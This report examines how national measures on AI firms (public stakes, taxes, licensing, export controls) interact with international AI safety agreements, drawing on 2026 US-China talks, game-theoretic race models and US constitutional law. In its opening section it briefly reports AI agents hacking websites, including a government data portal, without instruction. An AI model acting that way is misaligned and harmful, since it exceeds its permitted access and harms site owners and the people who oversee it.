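# Combining National Measures on AI Firms with International Agreements on AI Safety

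## National measures, international agreements and how they connect

Governments act on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both nationally and internationally. They can take shares in AI companies, tax them, or require official approval before the companies train, release or export a model. They can also negotiate international agreements on AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from people misusing AI systems or from systems acting outside human control. Some governments now do both. In one week of November 2026, the United States tightened its rules on China's access to AI chips and discussed AI safety with China's president.

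Most of the activity that worries these governments happens inside companies. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists several risks that concern both Washington and Beijing, including hacking of infrastructure, help with building bioweapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that slip out of control. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, though no state had ordered them to.

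An agreement between states binds the states, not the companies on their territory. Suppose the United States and China promised each other that nobody on their territory would train a model above a certain size without outside safety tests. Either government could break that promise by doing nothing while a company went ahead. To keep it, a government needs power over the company, and that power comes mainly from domestic law. A legislature passes a statute, or an agency finds an existing one that covers the case; the agency then writes a rule, the company files documents or lets inspectors in, and the government tells its partners the result. Any of these steps can fail. Whether national measures help or hinder an agreement therefore depends largely on whether the measures governments are adopting now would provide for these steps. It also depends on motives, since a measure can change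 how much a government wants an agreement.

### Three families of national measure

A public stake consists of shares, or rights to shares, that a government or a public fund holds in a company. Voting shares let the government vote for directors in proportion to its holding. A government with 10 per cent can object to a training run, while one with 51 per cent can usually replace the board that ordered it. Non-voting shares provide little beyond financial returns. A board seat also gives the government access to internal papers that ordinary shareholders don't see. A stake does not by itself include the power to halt a particular activity, so a government that wants a veto must negotiate one. Officials might go easy on a company if the treasury profits from its share price. The usual response to this concern is to hold the shares in a ring-fenced fund, a public fund legally separate from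 the officials who regulate the company.

A tax raises revenue but gives the government no vote in how a company is run. It discourages whatever is taxed, but a company that is willing to pay can carry on. Taxes also produce information, because the authority has to measure what it taxes. A tax on profits produces company accounts, while a tax on computation would require readings from data centres, which are close to what a safety inspector would ask for.

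Some proposals combine taxes with public ownership. Under a tax paid in shares, a company gives the state equity instead of cash. For example, a company with 100 million shares that owes the state 5 per cent of itself would issue about 5.26 million new shares, which is 5 per cent of the new total of 105.26 million. The existing owners bear the cost because their stakes shrink, while the company keeps its cash. A tax paid in shares is therefore probably a weaker brake on training than a cash tax of equal value. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill and a proposal for a public stake in OpenAI have brought such ideas into ordinary politics.

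Licensing requires official approval before an activity such as a large training run or a model release. It lets a government stop the activity before it happens, and the application gives the government information. A licensing rule needs a trigger, and the one usually proposed is a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation above which the rule applies to a model. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

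Export conditions allow advanced chips or models to go only to countries or buyers that meet stated requirements. They affect people abroad over whom the government has no other authority. The United States uses them routinely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Controls on models can be less selective. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its two latest models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", as The National reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

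For a safety agreement, votes, money, information and the power to stop an activity are not interchangeable. If states agreed to cap training runs, a licensing authority could enforce the cap directly, and a government with a controlling stake could enforce it in the companies it controlled, but a minority shareholder or a tax collector could not enforce it. An agreement does need money to pay inspectors or compensate countries that give something up, but only once somebody has the power to enforce it.

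### Binding agreements and political commitments

A binding agreement is a treaty or other instrument that creates obligations under international law. States usually sign the text first and later ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. The treaty enters into force when enough of them have ratified it. A political commitment is a declaration or understanding between states that creates no legal obligation. A government that abandons one may lose trust or provoke retaliation, but it has not broken the law. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, and its title is little guide to that. Lawyers look for evidence of intent in the wording ("shall" as against "intend to") and in clauses on ratification and entry into force.

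An agreement's legal form does not determine its strength. A treaty can bind its parties to almost nothing, while an informal understanding can be precise and start working within weeks. A telephone line between two ministries depends far more on staff and agreed procedures than on ratification. Legal form matters most domestically. A treaty gives a legislature a reason, and often a duty, to pass implementing law. A government that has made only a political commitment has to use its existing powers over companies or persuade its legislature to grant new ones without a treaty to support the case.

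### Four ways a national measure can relate to an agreement

Sometimes a national measure implements an international agreement. The European Union plans to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention within the EU through its AI Act, which it adopted for its own reasons. People who call domestic regulation a first step towards a treaty tend to have this relationship in mind.

A national measure can also give other states a reason to join an agreement. Pax Silica, the American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies for AI, offers a small example. In June 2026 its organiser, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, announced Pax Pass, which The National described as pre-approved, faster processing for partners that ship AI goods through Panama. Countries outside the group do not get this benefit. Offering advanced chips to any state that accepted safety inspections would create a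 similar but much larger incentive.

Some national measures serve as a substitute for international agreements. In the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chip controls protect that lead, and a government that thinks its lead keeps it safe has less need for a promise from its rival. Voluntary arrangements with companies, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, could have a similar effect if they persuade politicians that the problem is under control.

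Finally, a national measure can hinder an international agreement. If a finance ministry owned a large block of shares in a frontier developer, any agreement that slowed that developer's training would cost the ministry money, and the ministry would have a say in whether the government signed.

The same measure can fit more than one of these descriptions. Export controls on chips are the clearest example, since they can give a state that wants the chips a reason to join an agreement, protect a country that has given up on one, or sour the talks. They give other states a reason to join only if the government would relax them in return for something. After the November summit, Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's chip exports, as Mint reported in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This suggests that the American controls currently serve more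 as a substitute for an agreement than as an incentive to join one.

### The Council of Europe convention and the UN bodies

The first treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature by European and non-European states in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. China has not signed. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. Too few had done so by the end of 2025. Until it enters into force, signatories have little obligation under it beyond not undermining its purpose.

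A party to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, adopt procedures for assessing and reducing risks, set up independent oversight, and report to a conference of the parties. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party can either apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The text does not mention public stakes, taxes or licences, though it does not prevent a party from choosing a licence as its appropriate measure. The convention is limited more by its scope, which excludes national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. That exemption largely covers a frontier model that is still in training and has not been used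 outside the company.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Neither can oblige a state or a company to do anything, and neither has a task concerning stakes, taxes or licences. States could later use them to agree on common facts, which they would need for a compute threshold, for example.

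China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, disagree about how much AI governance should happen internationally. After the September summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, Yeni Şafak reported in *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In November, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, the American public broadcaster.

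### The United States and China: a dialogue, a channel and an unwritten understanding

Agreement between the United States and China is more recent, and they have put less of it in writing than the headlines suggest. It began in May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject, unlike in the previous round of AI talks. The Fudan analysts expected the dialogue to lean towards trade as a result, and to make progress on export controls and the governance of models.

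The US and Chinese trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and agreed that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would set up an AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry added that the two men had already held a first session. After the leaders' summit that followed, each government published its own text. The White House version is in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passage together with the one from China's State Council. The passages match almost word for word. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange in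 November (the White House wrote "by November"), and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use it. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline*.

These are political commitments by the two governments to meet, talk and set up a channel. Neither text mentions public stakes, taxes or licences, or what either government must require of its companies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology in California, noted that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

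The channel's usefulness depends on details that the governments have not published. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. The channel also depends on domestic law, because a government can warn its rival about a runaway agent only if it knows about the agent. It will know early only if the company has a duty to report or officials can already see some of what happens inside the company.

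Bessent gave the fullest public account of American aims in a speech on 10 November, at a New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (date and place from EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents and said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by The Straits Times. A licensing rule would naturally cover testing before release, so this is the closest the bilateral talks have come to one of the national measures defined above. However, one minister's speech creates no obligation, and neither country would have to adopt the practices the other shared.

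A few days later, shortly before the next summit, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency channel Bessent and He had discussed in September was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Press accounts describe an understanding about military AI but do not report that the channel opened.

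Bessent is the only source for that understanding. On 20 November he told the television network CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States did sign a text in Shenzhen that day, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover UN reform, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, and contain no reference to AI.

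The Chinese account is also more general than Bessent's. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary named no limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz observed in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article recalled that in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend this to a much wider range of operations. But neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Shenzhen understanding can fairly be called a political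 commitment on human control of AI, but so far only the American side has described a specifically military commitment, and China has not confirmed it. The military part is also the one item here that would need little domestic law over companies, and no stakes, taxes or licences, because governments command their armed forces directly.

National measures did come up that week, but separately. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, which could be useful because the same official could in principle trade concessions on chips for concessions in the talks. Bessent presented the two as unrelated, saying the military understanding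 had "nothing to do with competition".

Few observers expect these talks to produce a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said after the Shenzhen gathering that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report that Mint cited. That is hard to reconcile with his attack on "globalist regulation" there, unless he meant that each country should regulate at home. If so, national measures would take the place of an agreement, and nothing would coordinate them.

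### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States has put more in writing with its partners than with its rival. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, all participants in Pax Silica. Tulsa Today, in *Secure Foundations* (2026), reprinted the State Department's release with the full text. The signatories set out a "common understanding" of the need to protect sensitive technologies in AI supply chains and the critical infrastructure, from ports to energy systems, on which those supply chains depend. They call this a shared endeavour and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department listed five proposed groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security and resilience.

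The Declaration is again a political commitment, with no ratification clause, no deadline and no way to check compliance. A signatory that only attended a working group would be hard to accuse of a breach. The Declaration took effect on signature, in so far as a statement of common understanding can, but the groups that would give it practical content were still only proposed. More countries may join. According to Helberg's account in the Financial Times, relayed by A News in *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the following week. Ten days after the ceremony, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted the United States and nine others as signatories.

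This text does not mention public stakes, taxes or licences either, though two passages are related to them. The signatories reaffirm cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which in practice must include export controls. They also want coordinated efforts against "non-market policies and practices", while protecting private investment and a level playing field. The likely target is China's support for its own industry, but a partner might also cite the phrase against a government that took large shareholdings in its AI companies.

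In June, 35 countries signed an earlier Pax Silica text, a declaration on AI opportunity, which points more plainly against restrictive national measures. MLex described it as a declaration on regulatory policy in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*. In remarks quoted by The National, Helberg said its idea was that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He said this in the same month that his own government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. A State Department representative told the newspaper that promoting American technology and protecting it were "not mutually exclusive". Still, states can evidently use an international commitment to discourage licensing as well as to require it.

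Beijing's reaction to the San Francisco Declaration was hostile. VOA reported that a foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. These complaints could suggest that cooperation among allies was hindering an agreement with China, but AI stayed on the agenda when Xi received Trump in Shenzhen four days after the signing.

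## What game theory and economic models predict

Two governments can both prefer an agreement to a race and still end up racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations, each with a different remedy.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A promise to hold back is unreliable, because each side gains by breaking it. In an assurance game, which writers on AI also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each government wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Promises to hold back can then last without a penalty for breaking them, provided each side believes the other will keep its promise.

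### Which game are states playing?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derived a condition that separates the two games. In their model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first country to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

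A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is an assurance game. Suppose coming first is worth 20 more than coming second, and x is 30 per cent. The gain is then 0.2 × 20 = 4, so mutual restraint is stable if c exceeds 4. But once one country has accelerated, both lose c whatever the other does, so the other does better by accelerating too, however large c is.

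Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which ordinary AI progress yields a return each round until AGI arrives. Restraint can then last if mutual restraint yields more per round than mutual acceleration and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Governments that expect AGI within a year or two have less reason to protect those returns. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

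The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the dividing line as a probability of catastrophe. If winning has value W and catastrophe does harm D, racing alone stops being worthwhile once that probability exceeds W/(W + D). The line is at 10 per cent for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. But nobody can measure that ratio, and a commenter on the essay replied that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, which would put the line at 50 per cent.

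*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. It assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of researchers, and it measures the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and fairly low technical uncertainty, its formulas imply that both states race if the harm is below about 1.6, and that each would pause even while the other raced if it is above 8.9. Between those values they face an assurance game, in which each would pause if it were confident that the other would too. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 per cent, the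 two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a credible plan to share the benefits of AI could make a moratorium easier to sustain. When one state is well ahead, the model can also predict that the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it.

The type of game also determines how good verification has to be. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that in a trust dilemma each state needs only enough confidence in the other, and that the required level falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to mutual racing. Verification could then be far from perfect and still be sufficient. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning. By that measure, verified limits probably do well if they keep a defector from building a large lead.

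### How competition erodes safety

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

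When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With enmity e between teams, winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case out of n, the number of teams, in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, full enmity and two teams, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

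In the model, the chance of disaster surprisingly rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a narrow margin sees that it has to cut corners. This result concerns knowledge of capabilities in a race without limits, so it does not necessarily count against the openness that agreements depend on. Inspectors who reported only whether a country had stayed under a limit would reveal much less. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

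National measures could change some of these quantities. A government that merged its domestic laboratories would reduce n, which lowers the risk in most versions of the model, and shared financial interests would reduce e. However, teams in the model cannot sign an agreement, and at full enmity they regard losing as being as bad as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues allowed disaster to be worse than losing, which makes a stable moratorium possible in their model.

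### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled an agreement in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Either can secretly resume, and both pay for monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer, and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if the other doesn't find out in time and loses 1.5 if it does. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, even though 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed.

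Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. At the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years of full compliance, it would need only 5.74 months, although the visible gap between them hasn't changed. Monitoring therefore has to become more intense to detect cheating in time, and after 18.9 months it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause viable until month 31.8, while doubling it means the pause can't start. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the pause is viable for only 10.9 months.

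Some national measures could allow more time. A licensing authority that already collected readings from data centres would presumably make monitoring cheaper. Export conditions could also help. In Gan's simulations, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, to represent hardware restrictions, lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Gan left out the drawbacks of such restrictions, including any reduction in the follower's willingness to sign.

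The mechanism in Gan's model is more believable than its dates. He acknowledged that the values he gave to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The results depend even more on other assumptions, such as whether the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. In the model, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does and 79 per cent if it doesn't.

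### Self-enforcing treaties and clubs

There is no world government to force states to join a treaty or stay in one, so a lasting treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett, who argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make both participation and compliance self-enforcing.

A hypothetical example shows why that is difficult. Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 5, and each cut brings a benefit of 2 to every country. If all ten cut, each ends up with 20 − 5 = 15. But suppose a treaty's members cut only when doing so leaves them better off as a group. With three members, each gets 6 − 5 = 1, and none leaves, because the other two would then stop cutting and every country would get 0. A fourth member would get 8 − 5 = 3 by staying and 6 by leaving, so it leaves, and the treaty remains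 at three members out of ten.

The economist William Nordhaus blamed this kind of free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Countries left once cutting emissions became costly, and "there were no penalties for dropping out", he said in a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). He proposed a club whose members impose trade penalties on outsiders. In the invented example, a country that leaves the full treaty gets 18 instead of 15, so any penalty above 3 keeps it in. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) reached a similar result with an economic model. Without sanctions, the only stable coalitions did very little, but small trade penalties could sustain a large one. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also restricted trade with non-parties.

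In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues applied the free-rider argument to AI. Companies and states may underinvest in safety because the investor pays while everyone benefits. The paper also pointed out that a great power may have enough at stake to provide some safety alone, though uncoordinated action by such powers can intensify a race.

The climate comparison is limited because a country that free-rides on climate policy mainly saves money, whereas a country that races ahead alone in AI may gain power over those that held back. Small penalties are therefore less likely to be enough to deter this. However, an agreement on frontier AI needs far fewer members at the start.

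Access to advanced chips is the obvious benefit for an AI club to offer, as long as countries must show restraint to get it. Controls that deny China chips whether it races or shows restraint lower the payoff of both choices, so they may not make restraint any more attractive relative to racing.

### Leakage and tax competition

National rules also face leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to a place without the restriction. If a licensing law stops ten large training runs and four of them take place abroad instead, leakage is 40 per cent. Leakage can also occur without any company moving, when foreign competitors expand into the market that restrained firms leave. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reported in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation partly because of a related risk, that competition between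 states could lead them to neglect safety.

A unilateral AI rule could be worse than no rule, whereas a climate rule with 40 per cent leakage would still achieve 60 per cent of its purpose. Gan simulated a leader that slowed down whenever its monthly risk reached a ceiling, while the follower kept racing. The leader's contribution to the global probability of catastrophe fell from 67 to 49 percentage points, but the follower's rose from 13 to 47 because it caught up at the most dangerous stage. Rules that spread the delay more evenly did better. When the leader reserved 5 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 25 per cent for safety throughout, the total probability fell from 80 to 41 per cent. In this model, the effect of a unilateral rule therefore depends heavily on its design, even before any agreement exists.

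Tax competition is a form of leakage in which governments compete to attract what they tax. Suppose two countries each have data centres with a taxable value of 100 and tax them at 20 per cent, so each collects 20. If one cuts its rate to 15 per cent and attracts half of the other's data centres, it collects 22.5 and the other collects 10. If the other then makes the same cut, the data centres return and each country collects 15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the standard remedy is an agreed minimum rate, such as the global minimum tax on company profits.

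Existing data centres can't move, so this competition would mostly concern new ones. A tax paid in shares would probably cause less leakage, because a company would have to move its legal home to escape it. Export conditions can also limit leakage from a licensing rule, since a training run can move only to a country that has the chips.

### A worked example with stakes and taxes

None of the AI models above includes a tax or a public stake. The example below adds them to a two-state game with invented numbers. Each government either restrains its frontier developers or lets them race, and the first number in each cell is state A's payoff.

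| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If an agreement imposes a penalty p on a state that races alone, racing against a restrained rival pays 10 − p, so restraint is the best reply to restraint when p exceeds 2. Racing is still the best reply to racing, because it pays 4 and restraint pays 2. The penalty turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side still needs to trust the other.

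How much A needs to trust B depends on the penalty, p. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, restraint is the better choice for A when q is greater than 2/p. A must be more than 80 per cent confident that B will restrain if the penalty is 2.5, but only more than 50 per cent confident if it is 4.

If each government also holds a stake s in a home firm whose value rises by 10 only when its own state races alone, the payoff from racing alone becomes 10 + 10s − p. The penalty must then exceed 2 + 10s, which is 2.5 for a 5 per cent stake and 7 for a 50 per cent stake. The stake also raises the confidence required to 2/(p − 10s).

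A tax that takes the same share of the gain has the same effect. At a rate of 5 per cent, the treasury collects 0.5 when its state races alone, and the threshold is again 2.5. Governments therefore have a financial interest in racing even if they own no shares. If the gain of 10 is all taxable profit and the rate is 20 per cent, the threshold is 4 before the government buys a stake. Adding a 5 per cent stake gives the government 0.4 of the remaining 8, which raises the threshold only to 4.4.

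Cross-holdings work in the opposite direction. Suppose the rival's firm also loses 10 when a government races alone, and each government owns a share c of its rival's firm. The penalty now has to exceed 2 + 10(s − c). Equal holdings at home and abroad cancel out, and if c exceeds s by more than 20 percentage points, a government has no incentive to race alone even without a penalty. Cross-holdings also reduce the fear of being left behind. A government that restrains itself while its rival races loses on its home stake but gains on its foreign one, so it receives 2 + 10(c − s). Once c exceeds s by more than 20 points, this exceeds the 4 it would get by racing too. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the holdings reduce enmity. Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, which would open AI developers to investors around the world, draws on a similar idea.

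Holdings that large are hard to imagine between the United States and China. The rival could also freeze the shares during a crisis, when they were meant to matter. If a government expects only a 50 per cent chance that its rival will honour the holding, the effective value of c is halved.

### Testing the assumptions

The example treats each state as a single decision-maker, as do most of the published models. Abraham and colleagues assumed that countries direct their companies' choices. Roussel and colleagues acknowledged that elections and other domestic contests can pull a government away from the country's long-term interest. The assumption of a single decision-maker affects what the example predicts about public stakes. A government that cared equally about every citizen's income would already count the firm's gain in its payoff of 10, whoever owned the shares, so transferring shares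 to the treasury would not change that payoff. The term 10s matters only if officials value public revenue more than private profit. They often do, since they can spend it, but the effect of a stake depends on how much more they value it.

The size of the gain is also invented. If racing alone raised the firm's value by 1 instead of 10, a 50 per cent stake would move the threshold only from 2 to 2.5. Dividends are unlikely to sway a government much if it thinks its survival depends on AI. A stake would have more influence when the security arguments for and against restraint are nearly equal in strength.

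Governments also do not know each other's payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries see the risks the same way, but one government may see a prisoner's dilemma where the other sees an assurance game. An agreement could then fail even though both would have kept it. Shared scientific assessments might help with this problem more than any stake or tax.

Penalties deter only if states expect someone to apply them. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and punishment, the nominal penalty in the example has to exceed 4 instead of 2, or 14 where the government owns half the firm. Punishing a cheat can also hurt the country that does it. In Gan's model, the response to cheating is to restart the race. With the much higher catastrophe risks from his own simulation, the leader at first preferred to keep waiting, so its threat wasn't credible until 6.1 months of safety research had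 made a race less dangerous. Trade penalties have a similar weakness, because a government that owned shares in a chip exporter, or took a cut of its sales, would lose money by withholding chips from a cheat.

The last assumption, that owners care only about revenue, leaves out the best argument for public stakes. Shares can come with votes and information, which could help a government keep its promise and show its rival that it is doing so. If the penalty is 4 and both governments take 10 per cent stakes, the confidence each needs in the other rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The stakes make restraint possible if the extra access lifts confidence from 45 to 75 per cent, but they break an agreement that would otherwise have held if it lifts confidence only from 55 to 60 per cent.

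With a 10 per cent stake and no negotiated veto, the smaller improvement seems more likely. Licensing can provide similar powers without the financial interest, and so could a special share with a veto but no dividend. A ring-fenced fund would keep the money away from the company's regulators, but it might also keep the votes and the information from them.

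## What domestic and international law permits

A government can bring a national measure into an agreement only if its own law and its existing treaties allow the measure. Most of the legal argument so far concerns the United States, where most leading frontier developers are headquartered.

### A tax paid in shares under the US Constitution

Senator Sanders's bill would make large AI companies give half of their equity to a public fund. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), an August briefing for members of Congress, has one sentence on whether this is constitutional. It says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law, but does not name a constitutional clause they could rely on. Lawyers outside Congress have made two main objections.

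One objection to the bill is that it takes property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. The post adds that otherwise a government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

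Congress can tax without paying compensation, so the dispute is over what counts as a tax and what counts as a taking. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* follows a proposal in *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, for a tax paid in newly issued shares. They point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells. They also argue that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of the old ones rather than confiscating them. Under the bill, a company would have to issue the new shares in proportion to each existing class, even if its charter forbade it.

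The oyster case helps the bill less than its supporters suggest. Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves regard fungibility as the most substantial hurdle. Under one line of cases, demanding something interchangeable, such as money, is a tax, while demanding a specific asset is a taking. No court has decided whether publicly traded shares count as interchangeable, and shares in a private company look even less like cash because they have no market price. Unlike oyster shells, shares also carry votes. Under the bill, the fund would vote its half and appoint directors who could put public safety ahead of the company's profits.

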